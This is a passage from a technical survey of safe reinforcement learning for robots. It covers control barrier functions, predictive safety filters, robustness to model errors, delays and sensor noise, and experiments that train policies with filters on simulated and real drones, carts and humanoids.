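Some 2026 methods merge prediction and barrier functions more closely. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let a simulated robot learn its dynamics, its reward and a barrier function h together. A predictive controller then samples many plans and rejects those that break the barrier condition. At every step of a plan, the model must predict

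h(next state) ≥ 0.95 h(current state) + Lσ

Here σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and L is the limit on how fast h can change, as in the stability method of Berkenkamp and colleagues. With L = 1, h = 0.4 and σ = 0.01, the predicted next value of h must be at least 0.39. If the search fails five times in a row, the controller ignores the reward and tries only to restore the safety margin.

The table compares this method with a similar planner that subtracts 1,000 points for each predicted unsafe state, and with a Lagrangian method that does not plan. Each cell gives performance, then the share of safe episodes. Performance is the return in the circle-driving task and the success rate in the goal-reaching task. The last robot moves like the cart, but in two dimensions.

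| Task | Barrier in the plan | Penalty in the plan | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 1,195, 100% | 1,275, 100% | 1,234, 97.9% |
| Unicycle, goal | 99.9%, 100% | 90.8%, 100% | 89.8%, 94.5% |
| Car, circle | 1,154, 100% | 1,239, 89.5% | 1,262, 94% |
| Car, goal | 98.0%, 100% | 77.4%, 100% | 3.4%, 84.8% |
| 2D cart, circle | 1,107, 100% | 1,149, 100% | 1,270, 100% |
| 2D cart, goal | 100%, 100% | 99.5%, 100% | 99.3%, 86.4% |

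Only the barrier method was safe in every episode of every task. The planner with a penalty was nearly as safe, and it earned more reward on two circle tasks where both were safe. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning ahead, with the barrier adding safety when the car drove in a circle. The 2D cart's simulated safety sensor also helped, because engineers had in effect built in the stopping distance by making the sensor enlarge each obstacle by an amount that grew with the square of the approach speed.

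The theory gives much weaker assurance than the test results. Kaypak and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set during one run of the car. An existing formula gave bounds close to one throughout, too high to be useful. Their new formula gave bounds near zero for the next 25 steps, or half a second, but for 40 and 50 steps the bounds rose when the car was near the walls. The calculation also used the true distribution of the noise, which an engineer would not know for a real robot.

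In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a neural network on past runs to predict whether the robot will avoid failure for the next H steps. The network's output replaces h in a barrier-style filter, which corrects each action with a single formula, without planning or solving a quadratic program. To guard against overconfidence, the filter uses the more pessimistic predictions from a group of such networks.

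On a simulated quadruped, this method reduced serious failures under noise, pushes and uneven ground, and the return stayed competitive. A longer horizon caught more delayed failures, but the network was harder to train and could become too cautious. The method has no terminal set, so a state that leads to a fall just after the horizon counts as safe during training.

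## Allowing for wrong models, late commands and noisy sensors

Every guarantee so far depends on a model of the robot, and most also assume that commands take effect at once and that the sensors report the true state. Small errors in any of these can cause a crash. For example, the barrier function h = d − v²/4 lets a cart moving at 2 m/s get as close as 1 m to the wall before it brakes fully.

As in the earlier simulator example, if the brakes are 20% weaker than the model assumes (1.6 m/s² instead of 2), the cart hits the wall at 0.89 m/s. If the brakes work as modeled but every command takes effect 50 milliseconds late, the cart travels another 0.1 m before it slows and hits the wall at 0.63 m/s. A sensor that overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.1 m leads to the same impact speed, because the cart starts braking only 0.9 m from the wall.

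A barrier function that allows for all three errors is

h = d − 0.1 − 0.05v − v²/3.2

where d is now the measured distance. The table shows how far from the wall the cart must start full braking, with each correction separately and with all of them.

| Speed | No errors | Weak brakes | Late commands | Sensor error | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.31 m | 0.30 m | 0.35 m | 0.46 m |
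| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.25 m | 1.10 m | 1.10 m | 1.45 m |
| 4 m/s | 4.00 m | 5.00 m | 4.20 m | 4.10 m | 5.30 m |

The allowance for braking error takes up the most space at high speed, while the allowance for sensor error takes up the most for a cart that creeps up to a loading dock. Even with an accurate sensor, the cart stops at least 0.1 m short of the wall. If the sensor reads 0.1 m too short, the cart stops at least 0.2 m short.

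### Bounding the disturbance

Engineers often treat a model error as an unknown push w added to the action, so that x' = f(x) + g(x)(u + w), and assume that w never exceeds some size δ. Let b again be ∇h · g, the effect of the action on h'. The worst possible push lowers h' by δ‖b‖, so the filter demands that much more:

∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −αh + δ‖b‖

This keeps the robot safe if δ is large enough and the motors can meet the demand. If δ is too small, the condition no longer guarantees that the robot stays in the original safe set, but the robot may still stay close to it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, showed that under a small persistent disturbance the robot stays inside a somewhat larger set, which grows with the disturbance. If the disturbance fades to zero at the boundary, the original set stays invariant.

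Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, made this graded guarantee a design goal. A set is *input-to-state safe* if the robot stays inside a slightly larger set whose extra size depends on the disturbance. They use the system x' = −x + x²u, where x must not exceed 2, to show why a buffer alone may not achieve this. With u = 0 and no disturbance, x shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, x grows without limit from any starting value above 1, so a buffer of 0.1, which allows x to start at 1.9, does not help. Setting u = −x² instead guarantees that x stays at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

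For a filter, the corresponding condition replaces δ‖b‖ with ‖b‖²/ε, where the engineer chooses ε. The robot then satisfies

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α)

whatever δ turns out to be. Consider the robot whose policy sets its speed, with α = 2, and suppose its actual speed can be off by 0.3 m/s. Under the ordinary condition it could end up 15 cm past the boundary. With ε = 4, its speed limit drops from 2d to 2d − 0.25, and it can go at most 4.5 cm past. If the error doubles, the bound rises to 18 cm. The engineer can put the boundary that far in front of the real wall.

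A smaller ε gives more protection but can demand more than the motors can deliver. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the smallest value that works in a given state:

ε ≥ ‖b‖² / (∇h · f + αh + M)

M is the most that the motors can add to h'. For the cart with h = d − v²/4, the denominator is zero at the edge of the safe set, because full braking only just keeps h from falling. No ε works there. The worst-case condition fails there too, because with δ = 0.4 m/s², the weak brakes' shortfall at full braking, it would require 2.4 m/s² from brakes rated at 2. The engineer first has to shrink the safe set. With h = d − v²/3.2, the worst-case condition requires exactly 2 m/s² at the edge, and when the cart is moving at 2 m/s, any ε above about 3.1 works there.

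Li and colleagues simulated a system that moves like the cart, with a disturbance of up to 3 and a limit of 15 on the action. Some settings kept the system in the enlarged safe set but exceeded the action limit. They let ε grow with h, so the extra caution applies mainly near the boundary, and they choose the settings in advance so that the motors can meet the condition throughout the safe set.

### Delays and gaps between checks

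The 0.1 m allowance for a 50 ms delay assumes that the cart coasts until the brakes respond. If the cart was accelerating at 2 m/s², it keeps accelerating during the delay, speeds up from 2 to 2.1 m/s and needs 0.205 m more to stop than a cart without delay. A fixed margin would have to cover this worst case all the time.

The robot can do better by using the commands it has already sent. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) use them to predict the state in which a new command will take effect, and check the barrier condition there. Suppose the cart is 1.3 m from the wall at 2 m/s. If it has been coasting, the predicted state has h = 0.2 m, but if it has been accelerating, h is about 0.1 m. An accurate prediction removes the effect of the delay on the barrier condition. When the delay is uncertain, they treat the prediction error as a bounded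 disturbance and add a margin that is largest near the boundary. They tested the method on adaptive cruise control. They also derive a condition under which the state and motor limits are compatible, since no action may satisfy both even when each can be satisfied separately.

A digital controller also holds each command until its next check. Suppose the speed-controlled robot is 0.2 m from a wall with α = 5, so it may move at 1 m/s. If it checks only every 0.25 seconds, it travels 0.25 m and hits the wall, although it met the barrier condition at the moment of the check. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prevent this with a condition that covers the whole interval T between checks:

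h' ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

Here γ is at most 1, and η bounds how quickly h' can fall while the command stays the same. For the speed-controlled robot, η is zero, so the condition limits the robot to covering at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance before the next check. With T = 0.25, α can therefore be at most 4.

For the cart with h = d − v²/4, η is 4 m/s². With γ = 1 and ten checks a second, the condition can make up to 2 cm of space unusable, and with 20 checks a second only 0.5 cm. Under earlier conditions, the loss shrinks only in proportion to T, the time between checks. In simulations of a wheeled robot among obstacles and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, Breeden and colleagues completed tasks that were impossible with an older, more cautious condition.

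*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead compares the current value of h with its predicted value at the next check, plus a margin for what happens between checks. Engineers using this condition do not need to know the relative degree, because even a command that changes only acceleration affects the distance by the next check.

### When the state is only an estimate

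According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), most robust barrier conditions assume that the filter knows the true state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) defines *measurement-robust* barrier functions, which drop that assumption and require at least one action that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. If the cart's sensor reads 1.2 m with an error of up to 0.1 m, the command has to be safe at every distance from 1.1 to 1.3 m. With a single wall, a command that is safe at the shortest distance is also safe at the others, but between two obstacles, an action that is safe for one possible position may be unsafe for another.

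Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined this condition with a backup policy and tested the combination on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. The method needs a bound on the estimation error, which is hardest to establish when a learned image model produces the estimate.

### Learning the size of the error

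Worst-case margins are often larger than necessary because the engineer has to guess the bound. *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to reduce them. One uses a *disturbance observer* to estimate the disturbance while the robot is running, so the margin has to cover only the error in that estimate. The other corrects the model with a Gaussian process, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did, and widens the margin where the predictions are uncertain.

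Suppose a Gaussian process estimates from data that a ramp pushes the cart forwards at 0.3 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². A margin of two standard deviations allows for a push of 0.4 m/s², which leaves 1.6 m/s² for braking. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 m/s², the same margin leaves 1.68 m/s², and the stopping distance from 2 m/s falls from 1.25 m to 1.19 m. Zhao and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to systems with many state variables, and that learning-based corrections generally give up formal guarantees in exchange for flexibility.

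A robot can also change α as it moves, since a value that suits an open floor may allow too much risk in a crowded room. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, train a group of neural networks to predict how candidate values would perform in the robot's current surroundings. The method rejects candidates whose predictions appear unreliable or too risky, then picks the one with the most predicted progress. In simulations with wheeled robots and aircraft, it was less cautious than filters with fixed parameters and kept collision rates low, though low collision rates do not guarantee safety.

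### SHIELD: a probability for a walking humanoid

A walking humanoid sways and slips in ways that no simple model predicts, so a bound on the worst error would make it very cautious. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, limit the probability of a violation instead. Their filter adjusts the walking speed and turning rate that a learned controller receives and leaves the joints to that controller. It requires that on average

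h(next state) ≥ q · h(current state)

for some q between 0 and 1. Let σ² be the variance of the next value of h, and s the most by which h can fall short of its expected value in one step. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

e^(H/s) · (σ²K/c)^(c/s²), where H = qᴷh₀ and c = Hs + σ²K

and h₀ is the value of h at the start. With h₀ = 1, s = 0.2, σ = 0.05 and ten steps, the bound is 24% for q = 0.9, 3.5% for q = 0.95 and 0.2% for q = 0.99. The engineer chooses an acceptable risk, and the filter computes the q that achieves it.

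The bounds add up over longer periods. In the team's simulation, each ten-step period lasted 0.1 seconds, so a minute contains 600 of them. Keeping the risk below 1% per minute would require a bound below about 0.0017% for each period. The measured share of unsafe steps in the simulation was well below the chosen risk, and allowing more risk let the robot travel farther.

The team then used a 1.32 m tall Unitree G1 humanoid. They recorded about six minutes of walking for each of two controllers and trained a neural network to predict the distribution of differences between commanded and actual motion. The filter corrects for the average difference and adds a margin for the spread. In tests with fixed obstacles, the robot with a standard filter either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, depending on how conservative the filter was. With SHIELD, the robot walked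 past without contact, and outdoors it also avoided people with only its onboard sensors.

The proof covers a single obstacle and requires the true distribution of the errors. The network learned that distribution from recordings of walking without obstacles, where the filter did not need to intervene. Near an obstacle the filter changes the commands, and the robot may then make errors that the recordings do not contain.

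### Why a measured error bound can fail

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes filters that use a *Koopman model*, which expands the robot's state into a longer list of features whose next values depend almost linearly on the current features and the action. The barrier condition is then linear in the action, so the filter remains a small quadratic program. To allow for prediction errors, Kushwaha and Biron set a margin that covers 95% of the errors in held-out recordings.

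The recordings came from a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions. On fresh runs of that policy, the margin covered 94–96% of the errors, as intended. It covered far fewer on the policies that reinforcement learning later produced, and only 3% on one quadrotor policy. Coverage tended to be worse for policies whose actions were further from those in the recordings.

This can happen with the cart that returns to a mark on its track. Its policy set the acceleration to u = −0.5p − v once a second, and its next velocity was v + u. In any recording of that policy, the next velocity therefore equals −0.5p. A model that predicts −0.5p and ignores the action fits the recordings perfectly, so the measured error and the margin are both zero. If the cart is at rest 2 m from the mark and a filter changes the acceleration from −1 to −0.5 m/s², the model still predicts a velocity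 of −1 m/s, but the true value is −0.5 m/s.

In the quadrotor recordings, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. The fitted model overestimated one motor's effect on vertical speed by 352% and gave another motor's effect the wrong sign. Kushwaha and Biron then recorded new data with much stronger random noise. The table shows the typical share of errors that the margin covered on trained policies.

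| Task | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 72% | 96% |
| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 54% | 88% |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 80% | 96% |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 31% | 93% |
| Walker | 23% | 64% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 53% |

Remeasuring the errors on new data, without correcting the model, also restored coverage on the quadrotors. But the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, and enforcing the altitude limits then took up much of the motors' capacity. On the two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, the model probably could not represent contact with the ground. For these robots, the team raised the margin during training whenever an error exceeded it and lowered it slightly otherwise. Without this adjustment, Walker broke its speed limit on 31.9% of steps instead of 2.4%.

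Even with better data, the margin would be hard to set because it affects the errors it has to cover. It determines when the filter intervenes, and so which states the robot visits and how large the errors are. The usual statistical argument for such margins assumes that past and future errors come from the same distribution, but changing the policy or the filter breaks that assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the argument covers only one step. To keep the chance of any excessive error in a 500-step run below 5%, the margin could fail on at most about 0.01% of steps, and Kushwaha and Biron had too little data to calculate such a margin.

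### Testing the filtered robot as a whole

Their remedy is to test the finished policy and filter together:

1. Before testing, the engineer fixes an acceptable risk, such as 5% unsafe runs, and a list of margins from large to small.
2. The robot completes 300 fresh runs with the largest margin. It passes if at most 8 are unsafe.
3. The engineer repeats the test with the next margin, using new runs, and stops at the first failure.
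4. The robot uses the last margin that passed.

This procedure has at most a 5% chance of approving a margin whose true risk is above 5%. The proof makes no assumption about the model, because the procedure tests each margin on the states and errors that the margin itself causes. It does require independent runs under the same conditions the robot will meet in use, and any later change to the policy invalidates the result.

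Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed, and none of those 68 was unsafe in more than 4% of a further 200 runs. Many quadrotor policies passed with no margin because they rarely came near their limits. Walker, by contrast, was near its speed limit on 69% of steps. Its certified margins cut the share of unsafe runs from 80% to 0.1%, but its return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because it moved slowly.

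A large margin can also make a robot fail the test. On a task where a cart balances a pole, the largest margin gave the filter conflicting constraints, so every policy failed at once. The team then had to test a second list, and this raised the allowed chance of a wrong approval to 10%. In a narrow corridor where a robot had to turn before it could push away from the wall, none of the policies trained with soft actor-critic passed at any margin, because the filter looked only one step ahead.

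All of these results come from simulation. They replace those in an earlier version of the study. After an audit, Kushwaha and Biron withdrew that version's claims of formal safety at every step. Among other problems, the benchmark had started about two thirds of the 3D quadrotor runs outside the angle limit.

### Randomising the simulator instead

Many roboticists use *domain randomisation* instead of calculating an error bound. They vary the simulator during training so that the policy has to work on many slightly different robots. For the cart, every run might use a different braking strength between 1.4 and 2.2 m/s², a delay of up to 80 ms and a sensor error of up to 0.1 m. At 2 m/s, a cautious policy would learn to start braking about 1.7 m from the wall, which is enough for the worst combination of these values if the cart is coasting. A policy with memory could do better by adjusting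 its braking according to how strongly the cart slows.

The method needs no barrier function, and it can cover errors that are hard to express as a bounded disturbance, such as a foot that slips. Controllers trained this way can also work on real machines. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues trained a controller for a robot arm to push an object to a target. They trained it entirely in simulation with randomised dynamics, and it performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation.

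Kushwaha and Biron's experiments also show that a penalty can be safer than a filter when the robot changes. When they made the simulated 3D quadrotor 5% heavier, the policies with a filter broke the altitude limit in every run, even when the filter used an exact model of the original quadrotor. The extra weight used up half of the available thrust adjustment. Policies trained with a penalty and no filter broke the limit in 65% of runs when hovering and 73% when following a path. With a quadrotor 5% lighter, the filtered policies were unsafe in 26% of hovering runs and the penalised ones in none.

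Randomisation still does not guarantee safety, even for the robots in the simulator. Training usually maximises the average score, so if one cart in 1,000 has very weak brakes and a crash loses 100 points, avoiding that crash raises the average by only 0.1 points per run. The policy may score higher by braking later and letting that cart crash. A real robot can also fall outside the range used in training. On the wet floor described earlier, where the cart needs 2 m to stop, a policy that starts braking at 1.7 m will crash.

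An engineer can randomise the simulator for training and then use the same kind of variation in a formal test. Kushwaha and Biron ran such a test, in which runs randomly included a delay, a biased motor, a changed mass or a downward force. With a suitable margin, 19 of 20 filtered quadrotor policies passed. No pole-balancing policy passed, because a one-step delay made about a third of all runs unsafe and no margin could compensate for it.

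## Training the policy with the filter in place

An engineer can add a safety filter after training or run it from the first training step. If the filter runs during training, the engineer can also subtract points from the reward for each correction the filter makes. Some engineers then remove the filter and rely on what the policy has learned. These choices affect how safe training is, how well the finished robot performs and sometimes whether it completes its task.

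Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, were among the first to train policies with a barrier filter in place. Their filter used a rough model of the robot and a Gaussian process that estimated the model's error from about the latest 1,000 measurements. In the simpler of their two designs, the filter corrects unsafe actions but does not guide the learning. In the other, the learning algorithm improves a controller that includes corrections from earlier rounds, so the algorithm searches mainly among safe policies. In tests on balancing a pendulum and following other cars, their method kept both systems safe throughout training and needed less data than standard algorithms.

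When the motors are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition, the filter gets as close as it can. Cheng and colleagues bound how far outside the safe set the robot can then go. For example, if the condition lets h fall by at most 10% per step and the robot misses this target by at most 1 cm per step, it can end up at most 10 cm outside the set.

### Whether filtering limits the final policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a *perfect filter* does not lower performance in the long run. Many engineers expect a filter to do so because it blocks some of the actions that the algorithm tries. A perfect filter keeps the robot in the viability kernel whatever the policy proposes, and it changes an action only if that action would take the robot out of the kernel. It may substitute any safe action, not just the nearest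 one.

The proof compares two problems. In one, the robot may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose anything, and the filter replaces unsafe proposals. With the filter, the policy can get any safe action executed by proposing it, and it can never get an unsafe action executed. In every state, the robot can therefore execute exactly the same actions in both problems. The best achievable value of a state s satisfies

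V(s) = max [ r + γ · (expected V of the next state) ]

where the maximum is over the actions that the robot can execute. Both problems give the same equation. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal. If a trained policy comes within 1 point of the best return in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together come within 1 point of the best safe policy.

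Oh and colleagues also prove that training is safe from the first step if every run starts in the kernel. An algorithm that converges on ordinary learning problems also converges with the filter in place, because the filter acts like part of the environment.

#### When the filter is not perfect

A perfect filter needs the exact kernel, which engineers can rarely compute. Most practical filters block some safe actions as well as unsafe ones. In the earlier example of a robot that sets its own speed, a robot 0.5 m from a wall that makes ten decisions a second could drive at 5 m/s for one step and stop at the wall, but a barrier filter with α = 2 limits it to 1 m/s. With this barrier filter, a robot that starts 3 m away and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s takes 2.9 seconds to get within 5 cm of the wall. A perfect filter would let it get there in 2.0 seconds, and training cannot recover the difference.

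The proof still works for a smaller safe set if the filter passes every action that keeps the robot inside that set. Training then finds the best policy that the filter allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy. The theorem also requires a fixed filter, whereas the filter of Cheng and colleagues changes as its model improves. Safety must also hold for every possible outcome of an action, so the kernel might be empty if a gust could be arbitrarily strong.

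The theorem does not cover how long training takes. A filter could leave the best policy unchanged and still make it much harder to find.

### Zero violations in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated two-wheeled car. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned points for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations had 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other, far too many for a grid, so the team trained one neural network to estimate safety and another as a fallback policy.

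The *value-based* filter switched to the fallback policy if the safety estimate fell below a threshold. The *rollout-based* filter used model predictive shielding, simulating up to 100 steps of the fallback policy to check that the car could stop safely.

The team trained the filtered policies with soft actor-critic (SAC) and compared them with CPO, which limits average cost, and with unfiltered SAC, which lost all future rewards after a violation because the episode ended. They trained each method five times.

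With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in either task. With the value-based filter, it had some because the network made errors, but fewer than with CPO or unfiltered SAC. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

On Goal, both filtered policies earned about as much as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter earned a clearly higher return than any other and learned much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the Circle reward favours speed, which tends to drive an unfiltered car into the wall. The filter prevents those crashes, so more of the data comes from useful driving.

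These results support the theorem, but the comparison favours the filters in two ways. The violation counts leave out the two million simulated steps that the team used to train the fallback policy, while the Goal policy trained for 100,000 steps. The step budget was also short for CPO, which learns from fresh data in each round. When the team ran CPO until it converged, it matched the other methods on Goal and the value-based filter on Circle.

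The zero violations also depended on accurate prediction. The rollout-based filter made its predictions with the same simulator the car was driving in, and a real car would not have a perfect model of its surroundings.

### Penalising corrections

A filter can hide the differences between proposed actions from the learning algorithm. With the robot 0.5 m from the wall and α = 2, the filter reduces proposals of 1.1, 1.5 and 3 m/s to 1.0 m/s. The robot reaches the same next state and earns the same reward each time, so the algorithm cannot learn from these outcomes that 1.1 m/s was closest to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. In two dimensions, the algorithm loses information only about motion towards the obstacle, and can still learn whether moving left or right earns more reward.

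The engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, which requires no changes to the learning algorithm. A second network, the *critic*, then estimates the filter's effect from data. The engineer can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The algorithm then calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one, as it does for the control-invariant layer in PS2-RL. For the three proposals above, small changes in the proposed action don't change the executed one, so these proposals give the policy no direction in which to improve.

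Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable values under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that arrangement could match or beat the other.

A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the robot loses 0.01 points for proposing 1.1 m/s, 0.25 for 1.5 m/s and 4 for 3 m/s. The reward now indicates which way the algorithm should move the proposal. A safe proposal incurs no penalty, so in theory the best safe policy keeps its full return, as it does with a large enough crash penalty.

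Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a simulated Crazyflie drone with a predictive safety filter to measure the effect of the weight. The drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, and the highest possible return was 250. The filtered training also started every run from a state that the filter could certify as safe. The table shows average results, and its fourth column gives how sharply the motor commands changed in flights with the filter.

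| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in commands | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
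| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training. The remaining 0.2% occurred because the team had allowed slight violations, with a penalty, so that the filter always had a solution. The filter had much less effect on the final return. The best filtered policy beat the best unfiltered one by about 2%, well within the spread of the results.

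With a correction weight of 100, the return fell again. A learning policy is partly random, so near a limit it proposes some unsafe actions even if its average action is safe. A heavy penalty for corrections probably taught the drone to stay further from the limits than necessary.

The predictive filter made each training step about five times slower in this simulator. But with filtered actions and safe starts, the drone passed a return of 200 after 2.5 times fewer steps than with standard training. Needing fewer steps matters most when each step is hard to collect, as on a real robot.

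The engineer also has to record the right action for the algorithm to learn correctly. For algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy's data, this is the action the policy proposed, recorded with the reward and next state that the executed action produced. The engineer may record the executed action instead if the algorithm can learn from another controller's data.

### Chattering and abrupt overrides

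A policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions can make the robot jerk back and forth as the filter repeatedly stops it, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, its policy always proposes full acceleration, and a shield checks its action ten times a second. The shield brakes fully for 0.6 seconds, slowing the cart to 0.8 m/s. One step of acceleration is then safe, so the shield allows it. The command jumps from −2 to +2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, then back to −2 for another half second. The cart stays safe, but these jumps make its motion rough and strain the motors.

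If the cart trains with the shield, it can learn to brake earlier and more gently. In the drone experiment, a correction weight of 10 cut command sharpness by 77% compared with unpenalised training without the filter. A simple violation penalty of 0.1 achieved most of that improvement. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also reduced chattering by having the filter match the policy's expected actions over two steps instead of one.

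They then trained policies for a real Crazyflie in simulation and flew each one five times, always with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375. A policy trained without the filter or a penalty averaged 264, and one trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 averaged 316. A policy trained with a violation penalty of 1 and no filter averaged 312 and gave smoother commands than the others. For this task, most of the benefit in flight came from using some kind of penalty during training.

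Abrupt overrides can also disrupt learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a cart to balance a pole at a target position. A fallback controller took over near the safety boundary and steered the cart to the centre of the track. Learning went well when the target was at the centre. When it was 0.1 or 0.2 m away, overrides became less frequent for about 20,000 steps, then levelled off. At the same time, the critic's errors rose sharply and the policy stopped improving.

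Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) · (policy's action) + λ · (fallback action)

The fallback controller's weight, λ, rises smoothly from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary. With one setting of the curve, λ is 0.08 when half the safety margin remains, 0.36 at a fifth and 0.60 at a tenth. The blend also multiplies the policy's random exploration by 1 − λ, so the robot experiments less as it nears the boundary. AutoSafe learns the shape of the curve along with the policy, and uses only the fallback controller if the robot reaches the boundary.

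In four simulated tasks, AutoSafe had no violations. On a quadrotor, its return was 741, compared with 18 for the same fallback controller with abrupt switching. The gap was much smaller on the other tasks. Abrupt switching did slightly better at regulating blood glucose, and on a four-legged robot the difference was well within the spread between runs. AutoSafe also trained a real cart to balance a pole, using a policy that ran on a Raspberry Pi.

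This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues. The theorem does not guarantee fast learning, and the filter with abrupt switching was far from perfect because its safe set was a small ellipse. Their rollout-based filter also switched abruptly, yet it sped up learning on Circle, where the best path was well inside the wall. Abrupt overrides seem to do the most harm when the task repeatedly takes the robot to the edge of the filter's safe set.

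### Removing the filter after training

A humanoid has little computing power to spare, and noisy estimates of its position can mislead a filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore trained policies that should remain safe without one. During training, a barrier filter corrected each action with a single formula, as described earlier. A reward term also penalised proposals that broke the barrier condition:

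(shortfall in the condition) + e^(−(correction)²/σ²) − 1

The shortfall is negative when the proposal is unsafe and zero otherwise. For the robot 0.5 m from the wall, a proposal of 1.5 m/s has a shortfall of −0.5 and needs a correction of 0.5 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the term is about −1.13. In their navigation experiment, the team multiplied this term by 100, so the proposal would reduce the reward by 113 points, while a step at full speed towards the goal earned 20.

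The experiment used a point robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 new environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy trained with no safety measures. This makes sense, because the filter had prevented crashes that the policy could have used to learn to avoid obstacles. The drone policies with small correction weights failed in a similar way. An engineer who trains with a filter and no correction penalty should therefore plan to keep the filter on the robot permanently.

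When the filter stayed on after training, the barrier reward made almost no difference here, since 99.0% and 98.8% differ by only two runs. When the filter was removed after training, most of the benefit came from the reward. Training with the filter as well as the reward raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, which could easily be chance. The filter helped more when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of runs without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward alone.

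Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it. Yang and colleagues describe such policies as having internalised safety, but a robot that fails in 7% of runs still needs a filter if a collision could hurt someone.

#### The humanoid trials

The team then trained two walking policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid, one to avoid obstacles and one to climb stairs. Each controlled the robot's 12 lower-body joints. The barrier was the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle for the first policy, and the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser for the second. Both policies then ran on the real robot with no further training and no filter.

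The robot located obstacles with a camera and changed its velocity to avoid them, even when an operator commanded it to walk into them. On stairs, it could not see the steps and relied on measurements of its joints and motion. It climbed 14 cm wooden steps and concrete stairs outdoors. It also climbed 30 cm steps, where a policy trained without the barrier method caught its feet on the risers and stumbled.

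The trials show that a barrier can improve a policy for a machine too complex for a simple filter to control fully, but they are demonstrations and do not measure how often the robot fails. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised the force on the swinging foot. These changes may account for part of the improvement.

#### Using a barrier as a penalty

In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) used the barrier condition only to calculate a reward, with no filter. They trained simulated cars to cross a busy intersection and compared this reward with two common penalties, one for small distances and one for a short time to collision. The cars earned a point for each successful crossing and lost one for each collision, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving.

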